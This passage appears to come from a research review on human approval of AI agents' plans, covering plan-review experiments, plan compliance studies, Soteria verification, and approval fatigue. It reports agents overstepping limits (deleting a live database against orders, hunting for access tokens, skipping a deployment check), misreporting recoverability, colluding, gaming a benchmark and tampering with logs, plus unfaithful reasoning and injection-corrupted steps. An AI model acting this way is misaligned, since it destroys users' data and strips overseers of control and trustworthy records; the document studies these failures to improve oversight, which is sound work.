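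People who answered the question about assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people who answered the what-if question accepted it most often, a statistically significant difference. But none of the three groups that were asked questions differed significantly from the group that was asked none, so the simple comparison does not show that asking questions is better than not asking any.

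In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, people who answered the question about assumptions had less than half the odds of an accurate judgement that people with no question had, although their raw accuracy was the highest of the four groups. The analysis also reversed the order of all four groups and found faulty tasks easier to judge than sound ones, when the raw figures show the opposite. This pattern would appear if the statistical model had been predicting wrong answers instead of right ones, in which case the adjusted result would favour the question about assumptions over no question. Until someone checks, the safest reading is that this question probably works better than the what-if question, and that its advantage over no question is uncertain.

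Participants rated the two questions together as more helpful than either alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce the number of faults they missed. In separate interviews with 12 people, five went straight to the draft and four began with the plan. The questions led some of them to inspect steps they had skipped. Someone reviewing an agent's plan has no finished draft to turn to. This may encourage closer reading, but it also removes a useful way to see what a bad step leads to.

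In a second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues varied what reviewers saw. Twelve people judged whether an agent had answered a question correctly, using three different summaries of its work. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary that set out what the task required. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. People who review plans may make the same mistake, since a plan is mostly a description of a process.

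For a third study, the researchers built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the older display were. That confidence could increase harm if people then skip a later check. These results are tentative because each study had only 12 people, and they concern reviews of finished work rather than plans.

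*Looks Fine to Me*, a 2026 paper on oversight of agents, reports that users in a preliminary study of 12 people were often unaware of their lapses in oversight. An aid that waits for the reviewer to ask for help would therefore miss many moments when it could be useful.

None of these experiments tested labels that mark a plan's risky steps. They also did not test previews, although He and colleagues suggest showing the agent's expected action beside each step. For the branch-cleaning job, a preview could put the command and the names of the three branches next to "delete the old branches". A preview would have been less useful for the Japan trip, because the agent could not name a route before it had drawn up any itineraries. If the software that applies labels misses a dangerous step, the reader may assume the step is safe because it has no label.

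### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have given people the same tasks with and without plan review, kept the other checks the same, and counted the harm. Chen, Zhang and colleagues come closest by counting problematic actions. *SHRIMP* (2026) has a useful design for separating the effect of reading a plan from the effect of changing it. 35 people directed a pair of robot arms with a plan they could edit, a plan with fewer controls that they could not edit in detail, and no visible plan. But the study examined how people use the interface and did not test for accidents. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) compares the efficiency, effort and success of two ways of writing plans jointly with AI agents, and has no group without a plan.

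The other checks matter because people already combine several. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers set controls in advance, plan jointly with agents, watch them work and review the results. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring what people detect, how well they intervene, how long it takes and whether they can recover from a failure, rather than only noting that an approval screen exists.

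A first experiment could adapt Anthropic's method by planting the same dangerous deletion either as a step in a plan or as a command in a permission prompt, and measuring how many people refuse it. If 13.6% of people caught the command and 25% caught the step, about 190 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Some participants should see only harmless plans, to measure false alarms.

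To measure harm, researchers would then have to let the agent carry out the approved plan on a copy of each participant's own project. The experiment should include some dangers that appear only after approval. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), for example, studied people who could watch, approve or veto an agent's actions on manipulative web pages. Including such pages would show whether people who have approved a plan become less likely to stop the agent when something goes wrong later.

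## Whether agents carry out the plans they declare

Correcting a plan prevents harm only if the agent follows the corrections, and nothing forces most agents to do so. The approved plan is part of the text the model reads as it works, and the model chooses each action based on that text and everything that has happened since the plan was approved.

An agent can depart from its plan in several ways. In the branch-cleaning job, it could skip a step, such as setting aside the main branch, or do steps out of order, such as deleting branches before checking their dates. It could add a step nobody approved, such as emptying a folder of old builds. It could also carry out a listed step in a way the plan left open, such as deleting branches from the shared server when the plan mentioned only "old branches". An auditor might not recognise this last case as a departure.

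Some divergence from the plan is sensible, because an agent writes it before seeing most of the evidence. If the agent finds that a branch counted as old under its 90-day rule holds a colleague's unfinished work, the safest response is to abandon the rule and ask. Research rules similarly allow researchers to depart from an approved protocol when participants face an immediate hazard.

### How often plans survive

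In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write plans and then carry them out in an ordinary agent loop, in which the model picks one action, sees the result and picks the next. The tasks came from four standard tests: simulated household chores (ALFWorld), two sets of website tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and real bugs in open-source software (SWE-bench Verified). A program then matched the declared steps to the agent's actions. It counted a plan as carried out if every step it could score appeared in the declared order, even if the agent also took other actions.

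By this measure, plans survived in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the test. (The paper's abstract gives a narrower range of 22% to 45% for three of the tests, but its own table includes the 12%.) Survival fell steeply as plans got longer. These are the results for one model, Qwen3.6-35B:

| Steps in the plan | Household chores | Mind2Web | WebArena | Bug fixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
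| Fewer than 4 | 67% | 62% | 66% | 48% |
| 4–5 | 37% | 32% | 59% | 22% |
| 6–7 | 10% | 18% | 40% | 14% |
| 8–10 | 1% | 9% | 18% | 6% |
| More than 10 | 0% (few plans) | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| All plans | 24% | 36% | 42% | 24% |

This decline could occur even if the agent doesn't lose track of its plan over time. If it had the same 72% chance of carrying out each step, it would fully carry out about 23% of plans with four or five steps, 12% of those with six or seven, and 5% of those with eight to ten. The bug-fixing results are close to these figures. In the household chores, the agent fully carried out fewer long plans than a constant rate would predict, so it may be less likely to carry out each step when a plan is longer.

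The percentages are rough. Two people judged 100 of the household runs, and their agreement was modest (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. An auditor comparing a log with a plan written in ordinary sentences should expect the same difficulty. Some runs may also have failed only because they reached the limit on actions. Even software that Oota and colleagues built to follow a fixed plan completed every step in 54% to 73% of household tasks.

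Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, gave agents a plan instead of asking them to write one. They analysed 21,120 runs in which a coding agent, using one of four models, tried to fix real bugs. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code, and validate the fix. They scored each run on three measures:

- **Coverage** is the share of planned phases that appear in the run.
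- **Order** is the largest number of planned phases that first appear in the right sequence, divided by the number of planned phases.
- **Fidelity** is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run combined, so it falls when the agent does kinds of work that the plan doesn't include.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three:

**compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)**

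In one run, the agent spent three steps looking through the code, edited it at the fourth, and submitted the result without testing anything. The fix didn't work. The agent covered two of the plan's four phases, so coverage was 0.5. Those two phases were in the right sequence, so order was also 0.5. It did nothing outside the plan, so fidelity was 1. Compliance is the cube root of the product of these three scores, which was 0.63.

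If an agent completed all four phases in order and then took a fifth kind of action, such as deleting a database, its coverage and order would both be 1 and its fidelity would be 4/5, for a compliance score of 0.93. The formula works well for studying how agents fix bugs, but a high score doesn't ensure that an agent acted safely.

Liu and colleagues also tested reminders by repeating the plan in the agent's input every five steps. All four models fixed more bugs, but only DeepSeek-V3 complied better with the plan, while compliance stayed about the same for the other three. Reminders are easy to add, and although they cannot stop an agent from taking an action, they seem to help when file contents and error messages have piled up since the plan.

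Following the plan did not always help. Removing it lowered every model's overall success, but each model also reliably fixed between 4 and 16 bugs that it had not fixed with the plan. In the cases that Liu and colleagues inspected, the plan required a test that reproduced the bug, and the model wrote a faulty test and then repeatedly failed against it. Another model, GPT-5 mini, tended to skip the reproduction test on easy bugs and write it for hard ones, as a sensible programmer might.

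### Standing instructions in real projects

Programmers can also leave permanent instructions for agents in a file they load at the start of each session. Such a file might tell the agent which naming style to use or where to put its tests. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared these files in 268 code repositories with the changes that agents then made. They had a language model write a small program to check each instruction, and could test 2,053 instructions.

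Agents followed 54% of these instructions in every relevant change, 8% in some, and 37% in none. If that split is real, an operator could find out which instructions an agent ignores and enforce those another way.

Some of the split probably comes from the method. Half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant changes, and 26% had only one, so their scores could only be 0% or 100%. Among instructions with at least five relevant changes, 86% were still at one extreme or the other. However, only 71% of the 94 checking programs the researchers inspected were correct. A faulty program may well give the same answer every time, making it look as if agents always or never follow an instruction. Some programs understated compliance by treating an example in the file as a strict requirement, while many others overstated it by reporting compliance by default when they found nothing to check.

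Voria and colleagues had to leave out instructions that produce no visible evidence. "Run the linter" (a program that checks code for mistakes and poor style) is clear, but the finished code does not show whether the agent ran it. Plans have steps like this too. If a reviewer adds "ask the owner before deleting a branch", the list of remaining branches won't show whether the agent asked, so an auditor would need the full log.

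### From compliance to harm

None of these three studies measured harm. Oota and colleagues counted skipped and reordered steps but allowed any number of added steps. Liu and colleagues penalised added steps only lightly, and only if they were a new kind of work. Neither measure would detect an agent carrying out a listed step in a dangerous way.

Skipping a step is often safe because it only leaves work undone. It becomes dangerous when the step was a safeguard, such as making a backup or testing a change on a copy, and reviewers often ask for such steps.

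In the invented example of 10,000 plans, reviewers correct 30 harmful plans and the agents follow 24 of the corrected versions. In Qwen's bug-fixing runs, the agent seems to carry out a single planned step about 72% of the time. If agents followed corrections at that rate, review would stop about 22 harms. If any departure from the plan let the harm through, the 24% rate for following whole plans would apply, and review would stop about seven. The right rate depends on what the reviewer changed, because an agent can violate "back up first" by skipping a step but would have to add one to violate "leave the server alone".

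Documented incidents suggest that actions outside the declared plan deserve more attention than the compliance studies give them. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. By Lemkin's account, the agent also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. He had not approved any deletion, and an accurate plan for a period without changes would have been empty. Replit's chief executive promised a planning-only mode and a separation between test and live databases. The separation would have been more useful here, because it would work even when the agent ignored its instructions.

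The internal incident log that Anthropic drew on for its classifier includes several cases besides the branch deletion. One agent met a login error and began searching settings files for other access tokens. Another, asked to "cancel my job", picked the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster and tried to delete it. A third prepared to post a script to an outside website to share it. A fourth tried to deploy software, failed a preliminary check, and retried with an option that skipped the check. Anthropic attributes the log's incidents to agents that were too eager to finish the task. It does not say whether anyone reviewed a plan in any of these cases.

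The largest incident began on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. A joint investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board (METR, 2026). About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents developed a universal cheat for the test within four hours. They then spent days working out how to make the scoring software accept it, and tried to tamper with logs.

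A person very probably had not read the agents' plans, since reading 20,000 plans at one minute each would take 333 hours. Software could have read them, but a plan written at launch would have described an attempt at the assigned exercise, because the agents had not yet found the cheat or one another. Steps that would look alarming elsewhere are also routine in a hacking test, so the reviewer would have had to allow them or block nearly everything. Monitoring the agents' network traffic was much more likely to reveal the problem. The attempt to alter logs also shows why an audit needs records that the agent cannot change.

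| Incident | Form of divergence from a reasonable plan | Would an earlier plan have shown the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Replit database | Added step | No, because the agent was supposed to change nothing |
| Branch deletion | Listed step done in an unspecified way | Only if the plan named the branches or the server |
| Search for access tokens | Added step | No, because the login error came later |
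| Cancelled job | Listed step done in an unspecified way | Only if the agent looked up and named the job while planning |
| Script for an outside website | Listed step done in an unspecified way | Only if the plan named the website |
| Skipped deployment check | Safeguard skipped | Only if the plan covered a failed check |
| Hugging Face | Added steps | Almost certainly not |

In at least three of the seven cases, the danger arose only after a reviewer would have approved the plan. In the others, a plan could have revealed the danger, but only if it included details that agents often leave out. Like the accidents in approved studies, these cases can't show how often review would work. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, and wants companies to log them systematically and investigate the most serious. If those logs included any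 plan the agent had declared, someone could count how many of the dangers were visible in advance.

### Does the plan determine what the agent does?

An agent's actions can match its plan even if the plan didn't cause them. One way to test for causation is to change the plan and see whether the actions change too. Liu and colleagues did this and found that the results differed between models.

When the plan left out the reproduction test, two of the models, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, still wrote one. When the plan put the test after the fix, Devstral-small kept writing it first. With no plan at all, most of Devstral-small's runs still went through the four standard phases, so its high compliance with the standard plan is weak evidence that it follows plans. The two DeepSeek models, without a plan, mostly found the code and changed it with no tests, so the plan had been influencing them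 even though they followed it less closely.

This matters for review because a reviewer who corrects a plan is asking the agent to do something other than what it proposed. If agents follow plans mainly when the plans match their habits, they will follow corrected plans less often than their own. The models in these experiments were small or already dated, and newer ones may follow instructions better. Whether agents follow corrections is easy to test by having a reviewer amend plans at random and counting how many amendments the agent carries out.

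An agent's stated reasons are no more reliable than its declared plans. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and examined cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Both models are now old, and using a hint in an exam question is very different from planning to delete files. Still, a reviewer should not assume that an agent's stated reason for a step is its actual reason.

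Anthropic, which hides the agent's explanations from its action classifier, points out that checks on actions and checks on reasoning can complement each other. Checking actions can catch an agent that hides its reasoning, and reading the reasoning can reveal a bad intention behind actions that look harmless.

A convincing plan also doesn't guarantee a good result. Oota and colleagues had a language model grade plans for household tasks, and found that the grades were almost unrelated to whether the agent completed the task (correlation never above 0.18). In the ordinary agent loop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's plans scored 2.84 out of 3, but it completed only 48% of the tasks.

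### Software that holds an agent to its plan

The simplest way to enforce a plan is to withhold the tools that the current step doesn't need. Del Rosario and colleagues give the example of a plan to calculate a total and then email it. While the agent is calculating, it has a calculator but no access to email, so nothing it reads then can make it send a message. In the branch-cleaning job, an operator could give the agent read-only access for steps 1 to 3, then allow it to delete only local branches at step 4.

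If an agent commits to its plan before it reads any outside material, hidden instructions in a malicious web page also can't add steps, but the page can still corrupt the contents of an approved step. Del Rosario and colleagues describe an agent that summarises a report from the web and emails the summary to a chief executive. An attacker who controls the website can put a fraudulent message into that email without making the agent depart from its plan.

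*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having software prove that a plan obeys a set of rules before the agent acts. The agent writes its plan in a small programming language, as a chart of stages with conditions for moving from one to the next. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a booking. The agent plans to look up the booking and cancel it if the customer made it within the last 24 hours. But the airline's rules also require the agent to confirm that the customer has not already flown any part of the trip. An automated verifier examines every path through the plan, finds one that reaches a cancellation without this confirmation, and sends the plan back for repair.

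The agent may still depart from a verified plan, so Soteria also checks each action against the same rules just before it happens. If Soteria blocks an action, it shows the agent the plan's remaining steps so that the agent can continue safely.

He, Desai and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks in airline service, retail service and file handling, and it allowed no rule violations with any of four models. They also added its parts one at a time on the 50 airline tasks, which gives a rare comparison between checking a plan and checking actions:

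| Checks in place | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, but no check | 13 | 27 |
| Plan verified in advance | 10 | 24 |
| Verified plan built from ready-made, verified parts | 12 | 22 |
| The same, plus a check on every action | 0 | 0 |

Verifying the plan removed only about a tenth to a quarter of the violations, and checking the actions removed the rest. This is the paper's most relevant result for anyone choosing between the two checks, though it comes from 50 tasks and two fairly small models.

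The zeros are weaker evidence than they appear, because Soteria blocks exactly what the researchers counted as a violation. An action that caused harm without breaking a written rule would be neither blocked nor counted. People also have to get the rules right. A language model drafted them and the researchers corrected the drafts, which took a few hours for each set of tasks. The researchers found more mistakes and omissions when they later audited the results. Airlines have written policies that someone can turn into rules, but few software teams have a policy on which old code branches matter.

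The verified plan may have done more to help the agent finish tasks than to prevent violations. With Claude Opus 4.6, the agent completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation under Soteria, compared with 56% under the best alternative. Some alternatives also checked actions, but they could not offer the agent a verified way to continue after a refusal. The systems also differed in other ways, and nobody tested Soteria's action check without a plan, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the plan.

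The paper's conclusion that safety need not come at the expense of usefulness holds for the airline and retail tasks but not for all the file-handling ones. Opus 4.6 finished 30% of the file-handling tasks with no safeguards and 19% with Soteria. Most of the tasks it finished without safeguards involved a violation, so the operator might prefer to use Soteria even though less work gets done.

### When the plan has to change

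Soteria also has a strict mode, in which the agent may take only the actions its plan allows at that point. Suppose a customer asks the agent to cancel one booking and look up another. If the plan covers only the cancellation, strict mode blocks the lookup, even though reading a booking harms nobody. The ordinary mode permits the lookup because it breaks no rule. The test results come from the ordinary mode, so they don't show how much work strict mode would prevent.

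Oota and colleagues compared agents that follow a fixed plan with agents that can revise the remaining steps after each step. In the household chores, revising helped all three models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, completed 63% of tasks with revision and 56% without. In bug fixing, revising helped one model and hurt the other two. Across all 12 combinations of model and test, agents did better with revision in seven. Sticking to a fixed plan apparently makes little difference in some kinds of work, but it does hurt performance when agents have to search an unfamiliar place.

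Writing exceptions into a plan avoids some of this loss, but only in situations that somebody anticipated. Soteria's airline plan handles bookings made within 24 hours separately from older ones, and the verifier approves both procedures in advance. The branch-cleaning plan could similarly require the agent to leave any branch with unmerged work alone and report it.

For other steps outside the approved plan, the agent can stop and ask for approval again. This second review has an advantage over the first because the agent knows more by then. It can list the three branches by name, or report that the deployment check failed and explain what the check was for. Strict enforcement would block the new step, and an agent with no enforcement would go ahead with it. Only renewed approval lets someone judge the step on its merits, but the work has to wait until they do.

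Software can do this second review quickly. In the airline and retail tests, Soteria had the agent write a new plan each time the customer spoke, and verified each one. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed within the permitted number of attempts. Each airline task cost about 12.5 cents, compared with 3.1 cents for the same model without safeguards. Frequent reviews would take a person much longer. In the invented example, the first review of 10,000 plans takes 500 hours. If a fifth of those plans changed once and each change took a minute to read, reviewing the changes would add 33 hours. If every plan changed five times, it would add 833 hours.

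The operator therefore needs a rule for which changes require approval. Leaving that decision to the agent is risky, since the agents in Anthropic's log evidently did not recognise that they had gone too far. The rule could require the agent to ask again before any unplanned step that changes or deletes something, which would have caught the deletion of Lemkin's database. A better rule would also cover access to passwords and tokens, since the agent that searched for access tokens only read files. It would also compare exact commands with the approved ones, since a plan that listed only "deploy the software" would still have covered the second attempt at deployment, which skipped the check. Changes that only narrow the plan, such as deleting two branches instead of three, could go ahead without a new review.

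An agent's request to change its plan also warrants more suspicion than the original plan did. By then the agent may have read web pages, files and messages from strangers, any of which could contain the instructions that led to the request. An operator who approves the change as a formality gives up the protection of fixing the plan early.

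## Reviewer workload and rubber-stamping

Asking for fresh approval whenever a plan changes helps only if the reviewer keeps reading the requests carefully. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic, which both sell agents, told a US government consultation that approval fatigue was a core weakness. Approval fatigue means that people get used to confirmation prompts and start approving them without looking.

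### Why a high approval rate proves little

A careful reviewer approves nearly every plan when nearly all plans are harmless, so the high approval rates people usually cite are weak evidence of rubber-stamping. In the invented example, 100 of 10,000 plans are harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of the 10,000 plans, and someone who never looked would approve 100%.

People can also approve most of an agent's actions while still distinguishing between them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling. People who decided on every action approved 94% of the actions the user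 had asked for and 40% of the others, or about 73% overall.

Better evidence of rubber-stamping would be reviewers missing visible dangers, approving requests faster than anyone could read them, or catching fewer dangers as requests pile up. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, reviewers missed visible dangers, and the results suggest that they caught fewer as requests piled up. A programmer can properly judge a familiar command in one second, so approval times are most useful as evidence when they are too short for anyone to have read the request, such as five seconds for a 300-word plan.

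A missed danger is evidence of rubber-stamping only if the reviewer could have seen it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens. In one case, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and asks to send it to the auditor, who is an approved recipient.

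| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Permitted requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24% | 14% | 33 seconds |

People with the short description approved more than half of the forbidden requests, but they weren't necessarily careless. Sixteen seconds is enough to read a sentence or two, and the description usually left out whatever made the request forbidden. With only 20 people per screen, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

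Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 107 programmers about how they handle permission requests. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default (respondents could choose several answers). A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so someone who approves most requests without much thought may still check a request to delete something. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so actual review is probably less careful than these figures suggest.

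### What Claude Code's users approve and refuse

The most detailed figures on real use come from Anthropic, which reported that users of its product Claude Code refused 3% of permission prompts and 39% of plans. Anthropic had earlier reported that users approved 93% of prompts, so the refusal rate for prompts seems to have more than halved. Users may have become less attentive, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad actions.

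Many users no longer see most of the prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules exempt programs that can run any code, so they let through almost as much as having no prompts would. About 62% of users had used the mode that bypasses permissions or had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

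These settings make the 3% hard to interpret. If users have exempted routine commands, the remaining prompts should be riskier than average, and approving 97% of them is more worrying. But the people who leave prompts on may be the most careful users, or doing work where little can go wrong.

Users who turn prompts off can still watch the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% of respondents step in while an agent works and 52% check the result afterward. Monitoring and auditing can replace action approval when damage is slow or reversible, but they wouldn't have saved the three branches.

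Some users are harmed this way. Of 290 reports examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a paper on how agents handle files, 80 involved actions that users had set the agent to approve automatically. Another 31 involved approval prompts that didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the script to run. The reports don't show how often automatic approval leads to trouble, because users seldom report sessions where nothing went wrong.

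### Do users refuse plans because they are dangerous?

The 39% refusal rate for plans suggests that users scrutinize them, but few of those refusals can be about danger unless agents propose dangerous plans very often. If 1% of plans were harmful and users refused every one, 38 of every 39 refusals would still be about something else.

The software's design also inflates the refusal rate, because requests for changes count as refusals. Claude Code's refusal option is "keep planning", and *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes another tool whose only alternative to approval is "revise". If every job eventually ended with an approved plan, a 39% refusal rate would mean about 64 requests for changes per 100 jobs, which is what one would expect from people working out what they want.

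Records of other disagreements between programmers and agents support the same conclusion. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to share them. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 46% of turns, yet an AI judge rated 87.5% of sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal and meticulously corrects how the agent pursues it.

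For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to find 16,118 such objections in 20,574 sessions, some of which came from the same collection. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of cases and misread what the user wanted in 27%. One user asked for pagination, meaning numbered pages, and got a page that scrolls forever. The agent went beyond the task on its own initiative in only 10% of cases. About 90% of all cases took extra effort or reduced trust but did no irreversible damage.

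Programmers who review finished work often object for reasons other than flawed code. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) cites an analysis by Watanabe and colleagues of 92 rejected pull requests that Claude Code had written. Maintainers rejected most of them because of the project's circumstances, such as a preference for another solution or the size of the change.

None of these researchers studied refused plans specifically, but together their findings make taste and scope the more likely explanation for most refusals. Such refusals still show scrutiny, since a user has to read a plan to dislike it. Reading for fit can also catch some harm. A user who wanted only local branches removed would object to a plan that named the shared server, without thinking of this as a safety check. The same user could easily accept a plan that fits the request perfectly but wrongly states that a backup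 exists.

Anthropic could get closer to an answer by checking a sample of refused plans for harmful steps. It would also need to check a sample of approved plans to estimate how many harmful steps users missed.

### The flagged sessions

Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those under manual approval and 2.4% of those under the classifier. The higher rate under manual approval appears to result from people clicking through prompts. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

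The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A difference in how often sessions were flagged could also produce the whole gap. Suppose each method covered 10,000 sessions, ten of which involved serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 160 of the manual sessions and 420 of the classifier sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both methods were equally safe. Something like this could happen if the classifier's blocks made a session more likely to be flagged. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged under each method, so nobody outside the company can rule this out.

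The users may also have differed, since the classifier was optional. If people working on live systems kept manual approval because more was at stake, their sessions would contain more serious harm even if they reviewed more carefully.

A harmful action in a manual session also doesn't mean that a person saw and approved it. Nearly half of users have rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and the classifier's mode doesn't apply the broadest of those rules. Part of its advantage may therefore come from checking commands that nobody would have seen under manual approval. That part would be just as useful to users, but it wouldn't be evidence of rubber-stamping.

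### Rare dangers and frequent alarms

People find it hard to keep looking for something that rarely appears. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images of objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one. They missed 30% when only 1% of the images did, because they gave up on each image sooner.

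In a follow-up, *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that people had become less willing to say that a target was present, but no worse at telling targets from other objects. Several attempts to change this failed. The researchers succeeded when they interrupted the task with short bursts in which targets were common and people got immediate feedback on their answers.

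Reading a plan differs from scanning a picture, so the 30% figure doesn't apply to plan review. The mechanism probably does, so miss rates from tests where half of the requests are dangerous, such as the one by Hossain and colleagues, are likely lower than those in ordinary work.

When doctors enter prescriptions, hospital software often warns them of an allergy or a clash with another drug. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly et al., 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of these alerts. The share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. So at some hospitals doctors were right to ignore nearly every alert, because nearly all of them were wrong, while at others doctors dismissed many that they should have heeded.

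Reviewers' workload also matters. In a study of alert fatigue in one clinical computer system, Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received during a patient's visit. They were also less likely to accept reminders when more of these were repeats. Visits with more reminders may involve sicker patients for whom the reminders fit less well, which could explain part of the drop.

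Permission prompts have both problems, because dangers are rare and the requests are frequent and repetitive. An attacker can exploit this. The *Singapore Consensus* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out or to show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

### How busy ethics boards are

Members of ethics boards are also short of time, though they don't face dozens of prompts a day. Experts told GAO that boards at universities and hospitals consist largely of unpaid volunteers with other jobs. In 1998 the HHS inspector general complained that boards reviewed "too much, too quickly, with too little expertise".

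Lidz and colleagues recorded 104 reviews in 20 meetings, about five per meeting. If a meeting lasts two hours, each protocol gets about 24 minutes of discussion, plus any reading members did beforehand. The most careful volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment spent well under a minute on each request. The boards had far more time but still ignored 39% of the gaps in the applications they discussed, which suggests that more time alone won't make reviewers thorough.

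Published figures on review speed mostly measure how long protocols wait in a queue. GAO cites a survey of 263 boards in which full-board approval took an average of 25 days at government boards and 44 days at university boards, but that difference is weak evidence of how closely anyone read the protocols.

The work is also unevenly spread. Independent boards made up 2% of active US boards in 2021 but reviewed 48% of the drug research in an FDA database, up from 25% in 2012. Some meet several times a week and can pay their members, so a heavy caseload doesn't necessarily leave them less time for each study. Critics worry that these boards earn more when they review more studies.

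We don't know whether boards miss more gaps in protocols as their caseload grows. Researchers with recordings of board meetings, like those of Lidz and colleagues, could start by checking whether boards miss more gaps in the last protocol of a meeting than in the first.

### A company that doubled its output

If overloaded reviewers let more harm through, damage should rise after a sudden jump in their workload. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests over 28 months at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told staff to double their output with AI within a year.

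The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level while the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Because the total had tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Yet the share of changes that someone undid after merging did not increase. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

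This is evidence against the simplest account of overload, that twice the work leads to many more mistakes. The reviews that were no longer being done may not have been catching much, or people may have been sensibly skipping the safest changes. Automated AI reviews may also have made up the difference, since the share of pull requests that received one rose from about 19% to 84%.

The constant share of changes reversed is weaker evidence that harm stayed constant. A reversal requires someone to notice a fault, judge it serious and undo the change instead of repairing it. An undiscovered security hole produces no reversal, and neither does customer data that has already leaked. He, Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects and incidents, and conclude only that quality did not suddenly collapse. Even with a constant share, the number of reversals per developer rose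 by an estimated 40%.

These reviewers were also reading finished code, which other programmers could correct later. If a reviewer wrongly approves an agent's plan to delete a database, no one can correct the mistake that way once the agent has acted.

### Reviewing less to catch more

The obvious way to reduce overload is to send reviewers fewer cases. Microsoft has argued for referring only higher-impact or uncertain actions to human reviewers, according to the *Singapore Consensus*. Anthropic applies a similar principle to its classifier, which doesn't check when an agent reads files or edits those inside the project, because reading changes nothing and a programmer can undo the edits.

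In the invented example, reviewing only the 2,000 plans with an irreversible step stops 19 harms instead of 24 if the reviewer is no more attentive than before. But it also frees 400 hours, some of which the reviewer can use to read more closely. The 2,000 plans include 48 visible harms, and agents follow 80% of the corrections.

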